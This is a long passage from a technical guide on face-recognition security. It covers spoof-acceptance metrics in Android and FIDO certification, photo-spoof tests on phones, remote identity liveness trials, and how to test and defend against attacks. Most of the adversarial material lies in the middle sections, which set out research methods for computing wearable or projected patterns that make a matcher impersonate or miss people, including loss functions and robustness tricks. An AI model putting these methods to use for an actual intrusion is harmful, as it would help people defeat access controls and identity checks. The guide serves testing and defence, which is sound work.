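E is the number of people enrolled, U is the number of attempts against each person, and S₁ to S_E are the numbers of successful attempts against each. With ten people, ten attempts against each and seven unlocks in all, the SAR is 7%. FIDO and the current ISO/IEC terminology call this measure the impostor attack presentation accept rate. It cannot exceed the APCER measured on the same attempts, because a fake that passes the detector must also pass the matcher.

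Laboratories can calculate different attack success rates from the same events. Android excludes any try in which the phone could not get enough data to attempt a match. FIDO counts it as a failed attack, because some detectors give no response when they detect a fake. Suppose a tester presents a photograph 100 times, the device gets no usable reading 50 times, and it unlocks five times. The rate is 5/50, or 10%, by Android's method and 5/100, or 5%, by FIDO's. However, FIDO also counts whole transactions, each of which may contain several attempts before the system decides, and this raises its rate.

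Android's three security classes determine, among other things, whether apps may rely on a biometric for payment. The table gives the main limits from Android's rules as of July 2024 and version 4.1 of FIDO's rules, published in January 2025.

| Scheme | Limit across all fakes | Limit for any one species |
|---|---|---|
| Android Class 3, the strongest | 7% | 40% |
| Android Class 2 | 20% | 40% |
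| Android Class 1 | 30% | 40% |
| FIDO biometric component, BioLevel 1 | None | 15% |
| FIDO biometric component, BioLevel 2 | None | 7% |
| FIDO remote face verification | 4% | 7% |

Android also limits the rate within each level of difficulty. For Class 3 the limits are 7% for Level A fakes and 20% for Level B. Android "strongly recommends" that no single species exceed 7% in that class, but the mandatory limit is 40%. Suppose a laboratory tries seven species equally often, three of them from Level B. One of the Level B species, a paper mask, works 40% of the time, and the other six species never succeed. The overall rate is 5.7% and the Level B rate is 13%, so the phone qualifies for Class 3, although it would fail every FIDO scheme in the table. An attacker who has read about the paper mask could use it and succeed 40% of the time.

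FIDO's laboratories make one fake of each species for each of 15 people and try each fake ten times, which gives 150 transactions per species and 2,100 in total. At BioLevel 2, a product passes if no species succeeds more than ten times in 150. Products for remote face verification, which compares a selfie with an identity document, must also accept no more than 84 of the 2,100. Many products do much better than the limit. Biometric Update's *Elan gets Level 2 FIDO Biometric Component Certification from Fime* reports that a fingerprint sensor from Elan Microelectronics accepted under 1% of fakes in 2,100 transactions when it was certified. A buyer should ask for the measured rates, since the certificate alone doesn't show whether a product accepts 1% of fakes or 6%.

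FIDO is now moving to version 5.0. At its conference in October 2026, the biometrics researcher Stephanie Schuckers said that the new version brings face verification closer to NIST's guidelines, with more people in Level 2 tests and lower limits for false acceptance and false rejection (Biometric Update, *FIDO testing experts address deepfake threat and biometrics certification changes*, 2026). These changes concern ordinary impostors and genuine users, so they would not make a certified product better at stopping masks.

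### What 7% means over five tries

If a phone accepts 7% of fakes and allows five tries, an attacker has about a 30% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.93^5), assuming the tries are independent.

As with ordinary impostors, the attempts are not independent, because success depends heavily on whose face the attacker has copied. Gonzalez and Moles (2022) showed this with Android's measure in *Facial Recognition Research*. The two consultants from the security company IOActive tested five phones with pictures of five people, usually making 20 attempts for each combination of phone and person. They unlocked every phone with pictures of at least one person. Some combinations unlocked reliably, some occasionally and others never. They acknowledge that the sample was too small to show whether ethnicity was the cause, but the differences between people are enough to undermine the 30% calculation.

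In the earlier test, photographs unlocked the phone in seven of 100 attempts on ten people. If all seven were against one person, the phone accepts that person's photograph 70% of the time, and a thief with five tries gets in with a probability of 1 − 0.3^5, or 99.8%. The other nine people are safe from this fake, so the average chance across all ten is about 10%, not the 30% it would be if everyone faced the same 7% rate. Because the average doesn't show how exposed that one person is, a laboratory should report its results for each person.

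If a phone reacts differently to a bad angle than to a poor picture, an attacker can learn from each failure what to change, so his later attempts are better than the first. Gonzalez and Moles found that the face-unlock app on the OnePlus 7 Pro phone recorded details of each check in the system log while it evaluated a face. They planned to use these records to improve their fakes.

### What no successes can prove

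Vendors like to report that no fake got through. How much this shows depends on the number of attempts, as it does for false acceptances. For n independent attempts, the largest true success rate p still reasonably consistent with such a result is the one that gives it a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

With no successes in 100 attempts, the 95% upper bound on the true success rate is 3%. With none in the 150 transactions of one FIDO species, it is 2%. Showing that the rate is below 7% takes about 43 attempts with no successes, and showing it is below 1% takes 300.

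The rule also assumes that attempts are independent. Repeated attempts with the same fake may not be, so testers usually learn more by adding people than by adding attempts. In the extreme case, where a person's fake either always works or never does, FIDO's 150 transactions per species amount to only 15 independent observations, and no successes would leave an upper bound of about 18%.

The measured rate for a product that barely passes also has a margin of error. Ten successes in 150 attempts is 6.7%, but the 95% upper bound would be about 11% even if the attempts were independent. FIDO allows for sampling error when it tests false acceptance by ordinary impostors, but it applies its limits for fakes to the measured rate.

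Android recommends a margin of error of five percentage points, so a measured success rate of 7% could reflect a true rate anywhere from 2% to 12%. Its table gives 385 attempts per person for this margin, or about 32 hours of testing for ten people. That many attempts are needed when the success rate is 50%. At 7%, about 100 independent attempts would give the same margin, so the main reason for a larger test is that real attempts are not independent.

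### Phones and printed photographs

Since October 2022, the British consumer organisation Which? has tested 208 phone models in its laboratory against the simplest attack, a printed photograph of the owner. The photograph fooled 133 of them, or 64%, as Speight reported in mid-2026. The share fooled was 53% in 2023, 72% in 2024 and 63% in 2025.

Most of the phones that failed use an ordinary front camera with no depth sensor. Google's Pixel 8, 9 and 10 also use an ordinary camera, but combine it with machine learning, and Speight considers them safe enough for banking and payments. Samsung's Galaxy S26 series passed the latest tests, although the S25 range had failed. Apple's Face ID, which uses projected dots, is also much harder to trick.

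The 64% is a share of models, not of attempts, so it can't be compared with Android's limits. It also isn't the share of phones in use, since some models sell far more than others. But it shows that a "face unlock" entry on a specification sheet is almost no guide to security. Most UK banking apps and Google Wallet don't accept the weaker systems, but a thief who unlocks the phone can still read messages and use the owner's email to reset passwords.

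Motorola replied that its face unlock is meant mainly for convenience and that it recommends a PIN, password or pattern for better protection. Its phones also require a manual code after a restart or more than four hours without use. OnePlus said that users must read a notice before turning the feature on, which warns that it is less secure than a fingerprint and that a similar-looking person or object might unlock the phone. Which? still considered the warnings inadequate on 27 vulnerable models from the two companies, whereas Xiaomi had flagged the risk on 26 of its own. Even an adequate warning at set-up is little help to an employer whose staff use their own phones, because the employee reads it but the employer bears the risk to company data.

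### Products for checking identity remotely

Remote identity checks face a harder problem because no one is watching the attacker. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023) tested 82 passive algorithms from 45 developers on pictures and videos that NIST had kept private. Several developers' algorithms detected printed photographs, replayed images and flexible silicone masks well. Some other fakes produced high error rates in every algorithm, even though all the attacks were publicly documented. The silicone results show that an expensive fake is not necessarily hard to detect. The study tested only software, without depth sensing, infrared or challenge and response, so it did not measure how well products that depend on them perform.

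DHS tested complete PAD products in its Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration (RIVTD), with 660 people and more than 1,200 attacks. According to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*, two of the six active systems and two of the 15 passive ones stopped every attack. For photographs shown on paper or a screen, the median error rate was 2%, but the worst was 88%.

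Passive systems were much easier to use. The median passive system accepted every real person, while the median active system accepted only 85%. Active systems failed 9% of users aged 18 to 45 and 20% of those aged 46 and over. A bank that chooses an active check for security may therefore shut out many of its older customers, unless it offers them another way to prove who they are.

DHS repeated the exercise in its 2025 rally, with six active and 12 passive systems. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that eight of the 12 passive systems met the standard for accepting real users, but only one, from Paravision, met the standard for stopping attacks. It accepted 1.7% of fakes and rejected fewer than 0.5% of real users. Three of the six active systems met the attack standard. One of these stopped every fake but rejected 6%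 of real users, just over the 5% limit. Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* identifies it as Identy.io's. Idemia's active system accepted 3.3% of fakes and rejected 4.8% of real users. It took 23 seconds on average, compared with 2.3 seconds for Paravision's system.

Paravision argues that passive detection is no longer the weaker option. Its result supports this only for its own product, since the other 11 passive systems failed to stop enough attacks. Results vary so much within each type that a buyer learns more from a product's results than from whether it is active or passive. DHS published the results under code names, so buyers have reason to consider other vendors if one that took part won't reveal its code name.

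Lighting and phone model can change the result for a single product. Howard and colleagues, who work at or with the DHS test laboratory, tested nine commercial passive systems on pictures of 634 volunteers taken with three phones. They counted a system as usable if it rejected fewer than 3% of real people on every phone. Seven of the nine were usable in office light with staff guiding the volunteers, four when an app took the picture automatically, and only one in low light.

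One system rejected nobody in office light, but in low light it rejected 66% of people using an iPhone 14, 38% using a Google Pixel 7 and 4% using a Samsung Galaxy S22. The vendors had set their detectors to reject about 1% of real users, so a detector tuned to that rate may exceed it in low light.

The study included no attacks, but its results matter for security because an operator whose customers cannot get in after dark will be tempted to loosen the detector's threshold. The APCER on the certificate would then no longer apply. Anyone buying a detector for a car park gate or a banking app should ask for both error rates, measured at the same setting in the worst light they expect.

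### Masks at payment terminals

The best-known attacks on installed terminals date from 2019. *Airport and Payment Facial Recognition Systems Fooled by Masks and Photos* (Roberts, 2019) reports that a team from Kneron, a San Diego company, used high-quality 3D masks to make purchases through Alipay and WeChat face payment in shops in Asia. At Schiphol Airport in the Netherlands, the team fooled a self-boarding terminal with a photograph on a phone screen. The team said it had also entered railway stations in China, but it could not fool the iPhone X.

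Kneron was developing its own face recognition and stood to gain from showing that other systems were weak. Roberts gives no number of attempts or failures, so the tests show that the attacks were possible at the time but not how often they worked. Alipay, WeChat and Schiphol did not respond to questions about their systems. Kneron thought widespread fraud unlikely, because the masks came from specialist makers in Japan, but suggested that criminals might target the rich or famous. The tests are now seven years old and are poor evidence about current terminals. They are still a good reason to include Level C masks when testing a till or a door that protects something valuable, since FIDO's standard programme would not include them.

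### Is 7% strict enough?

Some biometrics companies consider Android's 7% limit for its strongest class far too generous. Biometric Update's *Biometrics pros school Google on Android PAD specs* quotes Frances Zelazny, head of Anonybit, who called it "very very high", and Jay Meier of FaceTec, who called it "laughably bad". Critics want a figure closer to 1%. Both companies sell biometric products and would benefit if customers lost faith in the ones built into phones. Google replied that manufacturers choose which class to build, and that it strongly recommends telling users the class and its risks.

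Over five independent tries, an attacker has a 5% chance of success at a 1% rate and a 30% chance at a 7% rate. But a thief needs the victim's phone as well as a likeness, and must succeed before the owner notices and locks it remotely. Those conditions make a 7% limit defensible. The same limit is harder to defend for a selfie check that anyone can attempt from home against thousands of accounts, and FIDO's 4% overall limit for remote face verification is accordingly stricter.

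The critics are right that the class label is too broad, since a phone that accepts 7% of fakes and one that accepts almost none can both be Class 3. The 40% allowance for a single species seems a more serious weakness than the 7% average, because attackers don't choose their fakes at random. Making Android's recommended 7% limit for each species compulsory would fix that weakness without requiring the average to fall to 1%.

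## Testing against adversarial patterns that are worn, printed or projected

The fakes in Android's and FIDO's tests copy the victim. An attacker can also present their own live face and wear a pattern computed to mislead the matcher, or project one onto their skin. The face still blinks, turns and has depth, so presentation attack detection (PAD) has little to detect except unusual glasses or a sticker. Computing a pattern takes more skill than printing a photograph, so attackers have little reason to do it unless the system already rejects photographs.

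### How researchers compute a pattern

Wang and colleagues write the attacked picture as:

x_adv = (1 − M)·x + M·p

x is a picture of the attacker and p is the pattern. M is a mask with a 1 at every pixel the pattern covers and a 0 everywhere else. The formula replaces the pixels under the glasses frame or sticker with the pattern and leaves the rest of the picture unchanged.

The recognition network f computes a template from this picture. Zheng, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Face Recognition*, express impersonation and dodging as losses, which software tries to make as small as possible:

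impersonation loss = (1 − cos(f(x_adv), f(x_victim))) / 2

dodging loss = (1 + cos(f(x_adv), f(x_self))) / 2

Here cos is cosine similarity, so each loss lies between 0 and 1. An attacker whose similarity to the victim starts at 0.10 has an impersonation loss of 0.45. To reach a similarity threshold of 0.40, the pattern must lower the loss to 0.30.

With full access to the network, software can calculate how a small change in each pixel of p would affect the loss. It then adjusts every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process. This is gradient descent, the method developers use to train networks, applied here to the picture instead of the network.

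A pattern that works on screen may fail once printed. In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) let software alter any pixel of the face, and it fooled the network with an average change of only 1.7 per pixel. Printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9 per pixel, about 13 times as much. The researchers therefore confined the pattern to a glasses frame, where it could use strong colours, and added two penalties to the loss.

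One penalty, total variation, keeps the pattern smooth:

TV(p) = Σ √((p[i,j] − p[i+1,j])² + (p[i,j] − p[i,j+1])²)

Total variation measures how much each pixel differs from two of its neighbours. A single flat colour scores 0 and random speckle scores high. Cameras lose fine speckle, so they capture smooth patterns more faithfully. Smooth patterns also look less odd on a face.

The other penalty, the non-printability score, discourages colours a printer can't produce. For a pixel of colour c, it multiplies together the distances from c to each printable colour q:

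NPS(c) = Π |c − q|

If c is printable, one of the distances is zero and so is the product. The software then minimises the sum of the similarity loss and both weighted penalties. Komkov and Petiushko (2019) found in *AdvHat* that the printability score made no difference in their experiments and left it out.

### Allowing for movement and light

A pattern tuned to one photograph can fail when the wearer turns slightly. Researchers therefore minimise the average loss over many simulated changes of angle, size, position and brightness, a method called expectation over transformation:

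average loss = (1/n) × Σ loss(tᵢ(x_adv))

Each tᵢ is one random change. Suppose one pattern has a loss of 0.10 in bright light and 0.50 in dim light, while another has 0.25 in both. The first is better in bright light, but its average loss is 0.30, so the method selects the second.

Zheng and colleagues model the whole route from file to camera in PadvFace, their method for computing forehead stickers:

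x_adv = T_face((1 − M)·x + M·T_sticker(D(p))) + noise

D changes the colours as printing and photographing would. T_sticker bends, rotates and slightly shifts the sticker, and M moves with it. T_face varies the angle, size and lighting of the finished picture. The photographs used for x show different expressions.

Fitting a pattern to every condition at once can produce a poor compromise, so PadvFace starts with the easy conditions. It gives condition i a weight of 1 − lossᵢ/λ and gradually raises λ. At λ = 0.5, a condition with a loss of 0.1 gets a weight of 0.8 and one with a loss of 0.4 gets 0.2. At λ = 0.8, the weights are 0.875 and 0.5, so the harder condition has gained weight relative to the easier one.

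### When the attacker doesn't have the model

An attacker without the target network's parameters can compute the pattern on substitute networks. Averaging the loss over several substitutes makes the pattern more likely to work on the target, because a pattern that misleads all of them probably exploits a weakness that other face networks share.

An attacker can instead search for a pattern using the system's outputs. Sharif and colleagues did this with a commercial service that returned the three most likely names, each with a confidence score. They succeeded with all four of their chosen targets, after an average of 25 to 134 queries depending on the pair of attacker and target, but only with digital pictures. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) also describes a search that needs no access to parameters, and reports that the pattern still evaded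 the network used in the search when it was printed and worn.

### Results with glasses, a hat and a sticker

Sharif and colleagues printed their frames for about $0.22 each. Three of them wore the frames in front of two networks, one trained to recognise 10 people and the other 143. Each wearer tried to impersonate one randomly chosen person on each network. The table shows the share of photographs in which the target was the network's most likely match, then the share that also met a minimum confidence.

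| People known | Wearer and target | No minimum | With minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Man of 41 as a woman of 40 | 87.87% | 48.48% |
| 10 | Woman of 24 as a man of 24 | 88.00% | 75.00% |
| 10 | Man of 24 as a man of 51 | 16.13% | 0% |
| 143 | Man of 41 as a man of 62 | 100% | 100% |
| 143 | Woman of 24 as a man of 79 | 16.22% | 0% |
| 143 | Man of 24 as a man of 43 | 100% | 100% |

The wearers did not need to resemble their targets, but success depended heavily on which wearer was matched with which target. Dodging, which only required the wearer to avoid being recognised, was easier and succeeded 80% to 100% of the time. One wearer's frames failed completely against the smaller network until the researchers enlarged them from about 6% of the picture to 10%. He was the only one of the three who wore glasses in that network's training photographs, and the researchers suspect this made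 the network likely to identify anyone in glasses as him.

The test conditions favoured the attackers, who knew the network. The wearers stood at a fixed distance with neutral expressions, in a room without outside windows. At the minimum confidence for the larger network, the false acceptance rate was still 0.4%, 40 times NIST's limit. A follow-up, *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2019), used a generative network to design frames and reported that they were more robust and less conspicuous.

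Komkov and Petiushko attacked ArcFace, a newer network that compares templates instead of choosing from a short list of people. They attached a printed rectangle to a hat and tested dodging with ten people aged 5 to 36. In most cases the wearer's similarity to their own earlier photograph fell by more than 0.5, and it stayed above 0.2 for only one wearer. Many of the computed patterns looked like raised eyebrows.

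The hat still worked when four of the wearers tilted their heads or changed the lighting, but it became less effective as they tilted their heads back and the camera saw less of the pattern. It was also less effective against other networks. The researchers reported similarity scores instead of a success rate because success depends on the operator's threshold. In one benchmark, ArcFace's threshold rose from 0.328 to 0.823 as the permitted false acceptance rate fell from 10% to 0.1%. A wearer who scores 0.2 would go unrecognised at any of these thresholds.

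Wang et al. and Zheng et al. both cite *AdvHat* (2019) when they say that the 2016 glasses don't work against newer networks, but *AdvHat* reports no test of glasses. The claim is plausible, but an operator shouldn't rely on it.

For PadvFace, Zheng and colleagues designed a more repeatable test. Ten people sat 50 cm from a camera that moved along a cross-shaped rail, so each sticker was filmed from the same range of angles. The team used three levels of light and four expressions, and evaluated 5,880 pictures, compared with 128 for *AdvHat*. The rail covered only five degrees to either side and two degrees up or down, much less than people turn their heads at a door.

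The table gives the average similarities on ArcFace with a neutral face and normal light. The researchers adapted the *AdvHat* method to impersonation for the comparison.

| Comparison | No sticker | *AdvHat* method | PadvFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wearer with own photograph (dodging) | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Wearer with victim (impersonation) | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.30 |

Rahimi and colleagues' thresholds for ArcFace are a rough guide to these scores, although the two teams may have used different versions of the network. At a threshold of 0.41, which gave a false match rate of 0.1%, nine of the ten wearers would have dodged recognition on their average score. Only one would clearly have passed as the victim, and another scored exactly 0.41. At 0.28, which gave a rate of 1%, six would have passed. Meeting NIST's limit of 1 false match in 10,000 would require a threshold above 0.41, so a strict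 threshold offers protection against this kind of impersonation but none against dodging.

The attacker's facial expression also mattered. With a sticker computed only for a neutral expression, one attacker's similarity to the victim fell from 0.37 to 0.22 when the attacker looked sad, barely above the 0.18 measured without a sticker. A sticker computed for all four expressions kept it at 0.31. The sticker was less effective on other networks. It raised the average similarity to the victim by 0.21 on ArcFace, the network it was computed for, but by only 0.08 to 0.12 on three others.

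### Comparing the materials

An attacker can put a pattern on many things, and each involves a trade-off. This table is based mainly on the assessments by Wang and colleagues.

| Medium | Cost and effort | Reliability | Conspicuousness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses, hats, face masks | Low | Good | Moderate, since people wear them anyway |
| Stickers | Low | Good | High |
| Make-up | Low to moderate; needs skilled application | Uneven | Low |
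| 3D-printed surfaces | Higher; needs a 3D model and printing | Better than flat patterns as the angle changes | High |
| Infrared light | High; special hardware | Low to moderate | Light invisible, device perhaps not |
| Projected visible light | High; needs careful calibration | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |

Some researchers disguise stickers as ordinary decoration. *Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey of ways to hide a person's identity from cameras, describes decorative designs whose effect comes from where they are placed on the face. It also describes patterned face masks, which have stood out less since the COVID-19 pandemic.

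Make-up looks the most natural. *Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup* (2021) tested it on a two-camera surveillance system, which recognised participants in 47.57% of frames without make-up, 33.73% with randomly chosen make-up and 1.22% with make-up computed to prevent recognition. Random make-up therefore accounted for less than a third of the drop. The system missed people in more than half the frames even without make-up, so a better camera position might have made the attack harder. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) notes that make-up attacks have been difficult to transfer to real settings.

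Flat patterns distort as the head turns. In *Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2023) instead computed the shape and colour of a surface that an attacker could print and wear. *Adversarial Camouflage* reports that this approach transfers better to unknown networks and can also get past anti-spoofing checks.

Many cameras detect infrared light, which people can't see. *Invisible Mask* (2018) describes a wearable infrared device that attackers could reuse for different victims, unlike glasses printed for a single victim. Wang and colleagues consider such attacks less practical now that many cameras filter out infrared. Readers that use infrared to work in the dark or measure depth can't rely on that filter, because they have to let some infrared in.

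A projector lets an attacker target a different person without making a new object. *Adversarial Light Projection Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2020) reports preliminary experiments on 50 people, covering attackers with and without knowledge of the network. Some later methods use light that flickers faster than the eye can follow, so the camera records a pattern that bystanders hardly notice. All these methods need precise control of the light, which is difficult in a shop or corridor.

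An attacker can also superimpose a likeness of the victim. In *Ghost Attack*, Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026) used glass between the face and the camera to reflect a picture of another person into the camera's view:

captured image = (1 − R)·attacker + R·reflected face

This has the same form as the patch formula, but a constant, R, replaces the mask. The glass reflected about 9% of the light, so if both faces were equally bright, the victim's would contribute only 9% of the picture. The attack therefore works best when the reflected face is much brighter than the face of the person at the door, and lighting that person well should weaken it. The reflection fooled five recognition networks and three PAD models to varying degrees. The tests used portraits on a laptop in place of live attackers, included no camera that measures depth, and allowed false match rates of 1% or 5%, so the result provides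 little evidence about how the attack would perform against a strict reader with a depth sensor.

### Attacks on depth cameras

Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Physical-World Optical Adversarial Attacks on 3D Face Recognition*, attacked depth cameras by altering the projected light.

In the earlier example of a depth camera, a cheek 300 mm away shifted a projected dot by 50 pixels. If false light makes the software measure 51 pixels instead, it calculates the distance as 600 × 25/51, or about 294 mm. This one-pixel error moves the measured surface 6 mm closer, and an error of a few pixels could noticeably change the nose's measured shape.

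Li and colleagues' camera used stripes instead of dots. It takes N pictures while the stripes move across the face, and calculates an angle φ, the phase, from the brightness Iₙ of the same pixel in each picture:

tan φ = Σ Iₙ·sin(2πn/N) / Σ Iₙ·cos(2πn/N)

The phase identifies which part of the projected pattern reached that pixel, and the software uses this to calculate the distance. Steady room light adds the same amount to all N pictures and cancels out of both sums. Light that changes in step with the stripes remains in the sums and shifts the phase, which changes the measured depth.

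One version of the attack alters the stripes from the device's own projector, which requires control of the device. The other shines a second projector on the face and targets systems in which a neural network estimates depth from a single striped picture. With only one picture, these systems can't cancel out the added light by comparing several. Both versions simulate how the camera reconstructs the face and work backwards to the light that would produce the wrong identity. They also average over random head movements.

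Li and colleagues ran simulated and physical attacks, and report average success rates of 47% for impersonation and 95% for dodging. For the physical attacks, they built their own system from an industrial camera and home projectors, and they attacked research models. Their work shows that depth data can carry an adversarial pattern, but not that such a pattern would work against a commercial phone or door reader.

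### The gap in standard tests

A certificate may not cover these attacks. The July 2024 version of Android's test protocol excludes master faces and all other "non-facsimile based attacks", which would include glasses and stickers with computed patterns. A phone can therefore qualify for the strongest class without being tested against them.

Android promises to revise the protocol once research shows that such attacks work against depth-based face authentication. Li and colleagues had published their results the year before, but they had tested a laboratory system. Android gives manufacturers its latest test guidance on request, so a company buying phones should ask the maker whether the protocol still excludes these attacks.

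ISO/IEC's definition of a presentation attack is broad enough to include patterned glasses, but a laboratory can follow the testing standard without trying any. FIDO's examples for its three levels are all likenesses of the victim. One of FIDO's ways to check a fake is to see whether another system matches it to the victim. This check would also reject many computed patterns, because they often work on only one network. A buyer should ask the laboratory which types of attack instrument ("species") it used and check whether computed patterns are named among them.

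Detectors may also have had little training on these attacks. Fitzsimmons and Czajka list 12 public collections of fake faces for developing and testing PAD. They describe prints, screens, masks, make-up and synthetic faces, but mention no projected light or computed patterns. A vendor that relies on these collections needs other evidence that its detector would detect either.

### How to run a test

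The test should cover the whole chain, from camera to unlocked door. A pattern that fools the matcher may still fail because the detector identifies printed paper or the quality check rejects a covered face. Yang and colleagues found that most earlier physical attacks were easy to detect or ineffective against commercial systems. If the vendor can supply logs for the test, the laboratory should record which stage stopped each attempt. An attack that only the quality check stops may succeed after an update that loosens that check.

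Testers should use the installed reader at its normal threshold and repeat the test in daylight and after dark, since light affects both the colours of a pattern and the infrared reaching the sensor. *Controllable Evaluation and Generation of Physical Adversarial Patch on Face Recognition* (2022) describes a framework that varies pose and lighting on 3D face models, so a laboratory could discard weak patterns in simulation before asking volunteers to wear them. Tests with volunteers are still needed, because a simulation may leave out conditions that affect the installed reader.

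A black-box test shows what an outsider might achieve using substitute networks. In a white-box test, the vendor gives the laboratory its recognition and PAD models, and the laboratory computes patterns against both. The failure of a determined white-box attack is good evidence of resistance. It is stronger evidence than the failure of a black-box attack, which may have failed because the laboratory chose poor substitutes. If the vendor refuses to share its models, the report should state that the laboratory tested only black-box attacks.

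Here too, testers learn more by adding people than by adding attempts. If an attack either always or never works for a given pair of attacker and victim, ten pairs with no success are consistent with a true success rate of 26%. Testers should include randomly chosen victims as well as lookalikes, because a pair that starts out less similar can end with a higher score. In Zheng and colleagues' test, one pair's similarity rose from 0.03 to 0.41, while another's rose from 0.12 to only 0.21.

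Each wearer also needs a control, such as the same frames in a plain colour or a blank sticker. Komkov and Petiushko compared each patterned hat with the same hat without the pattern. Without this comparison, a tester may credit the pattern with an effect that any hat would have. Sharif and colleagues found that even randomly coloured glasses let wearers dodge the commercial service in several pictures.

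Research papers often report the share of photographs or video frames in which an attack works, but an operator needs to know the share of attempts that succeed. Suppose a pattern works in 16% of frames, as in the two weakest impersonations with glasses. A reader that examines ten frames and opens when any one matches would open in 83% of attempts if the frames were independent (1 − 0.84^10). The real figure would be lower because consecutive frames are similar. A reader that requires most of the frames to match would almost never open. Testers should therefore count one attempt each time the reader accepts or rejects, and apply the same lockout as in normal use.

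Testers should also decide in advance how many attempts to make, then report them all. *From Pixels to Reality* (2026), a study of dodging patterns displayed on a phone, made five patterns for each participant with each method and tried every pattern five times. Repeating the attempts helps show whether a failure came from the pattern or from a single bad attempt. The full results show how well the best pattern works, which is the one an attacker would keep, and how much work the attacker would need to find it. The average or the best result alone would not show both. Wang and colleagues note that the field still lacks shared test conditions, so percentages from different laboratories are hard to compare.

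### Which systems to test first

Unattended indoor doors are the best place to start testing. The lighting and the distance to the camera are steady, much as in Sharif and colleagues' experiment, and nobody is there to question a patterned sticker. The case for testing is stronger if the face reader uses a published network, allows many attempts, or accepts people wearing hats, glasses or face masks. Each permitted covering gives the attacker a larger area for a pattern.

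The next priority for testing is unstaffed payment kiosks that compare each face with every enrolled customer. An attacker there can try patterns for many enrolled people and keep whichever works best, so a test against one chosen victim would understate the risk. Phones with depth sensors and a limit of five tries are a lower priority, although a company that protects valuable data with them may still want a white-box test from the manufacturer. For a banking app that takes its own selfies, false video is a more urgent problem than printed patterns, because an attacker who can feed video into the app doesn't need to print anything.

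Tests of a watchlist system should cover dodging first. Testers can begin with hats and make-up, which attract little attention, and count how often the system recognises the same people with and without a computed pattern. At a staffed border gate, officers should be able to stop a traveller with a sticker on their forehead, so testers should spend more of their time there on make-up.

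## Choosing defences for the recognition model

If someone can open a door by wearing patterned glasses, the weakness is in the matcher. Presentation attack detection (PAD) may not help, because the wearer's face is live. Developers can train the matcher on attacks, add a detector for attacked images, clean each image before matching, or use a design that provably resists certain changes to the image. Each method works against only some attacks, so the choice depends on which ones an installation is likely to face.

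### Training the matcher on attacks

Adversarial training adds attacked pictures, correctly labelled, to the training data. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, write the goal as:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ is the network's parameters, x is a training picture and y is the person in it. The loss L is large when the network is wrong. The inner part represents the attack: the change δ, no larger than ε, that increases the loss most. The outer part adjusts θ to reduce that loss. Finding the worst possible change is impractical, so developers approximate it with a few gradient steps, and a stronger attack may exist.

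Usually δ is a faint change to the whole picture. Wu and colleagues tested networks trained this way on pictures of ten people, with patterned glasses covering 6.5% of the pixels. Under strong attack, even the best network identified fewer than 40% of the pictures correctly. Its accuracy on ordinary pictures also fell by about 20 percentage points, to below 70%. The networks resisted faint changes much better, which suggests that the training had prepared them for those changes but not for the glasses.

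The researchers therefore trained on rectangles instead, a method they call defence against occlusion attacks (DOA):

min over θ of the average of [ max over R and p of L(f_θ((1 − M)·x + M·p), y) ]

The attacker now chooses the rectangle's position R and its contents p, and M marks the pixels it covers. Tong, Chen and colleagues (2021) reported in *FACESEC* that this training improved one network's robustness to the glasses by 80% but failed against face masks printed with a grid of colours.

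The 80% also comes from an easy setting. *Robust Face Verification via Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that DOA was designed for recognising ten people, all of whom the network had seen during training. Phones and door readers must compare people the network has never seen, and Tong and colleagues found such systems more vulnerable.

Adversarial training can also make a matcher less accurate in ordinary use. In *PROVES* (2021), a system for checking where pictures come from, adversarial training raised the face model's false positive rate from 0.1% to 7% and made the model somewhat more vulnerable to black-box attacks.

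In *StyleAT*, Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) avoided that loss in their tests. They trained networks against digital edits that slightly age a face or change its pose. Such edits matter mainly where customers send in their own pictures. The training raised the share of genuine pairs that one network still recognised from 70.8% to 84.3% against moderately strong edits, and from 39.5% to 50.7% against the strongest. Recognition of unedited pairs stayed above 99%, but this was measured at a false match rate of 1%, which is 100 times NIST's limit.

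Training each network took about four days on eight graphics processors. Preparing the data took another nine processor-days, and the team needed several training runs to find good settings. A vendor would have to repeat the training whenever it replaced the network. Training on rectangles instead left networks up to six points worse against the strongest of the team's own edits than using no defence.

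### Detecting attacked pictures

A detector is a separate model that labels each picture as clean or attacked before matching. A vendor can add one without retraining the matcher. *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) compared detectors from several teams on four kinds of digital attack, three of them absent from the training data. The winning detector missed 0.19% of attacks but flagged 3.47% of clean pictures.

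That false alarm rate is a serious problem because attacks are rare. Suppose one payment in 100,000 is an attack and the detector flags 1% of honest customers. It then flags about 1,000 honest customers (99,999 × 0.01) for each attack. Even if it catches every attack, only about one alarm in 1,000 is real. The table applies the same calculation to three detectors from the challenge.

| Detector | Attacks missed | Clean pictures flagged | Honest customers stopped per attack |
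|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | 0.19% | 3.47% | 3,470 |
| Same team's more sensitive version | 0.16% | 16.98% | 16,980 |
| Team-Roma | 8.73% | 0.43% | 430 |

If one in 100,000 payments were an attack, a detector would need a false alarm rate of one in 100,000 to stop only one honest customer per attack. Confirming that rate would take about 300,000 honest payments without an alarm. A detector is therefore more useful for deciding when to request a PIN than for refusing payments. It is also more useful where attacks are more common. If one in 100 attempts made after repeated failures were an attack, a detector with a 1% false alarm rate would stop about one honest customer per attack.

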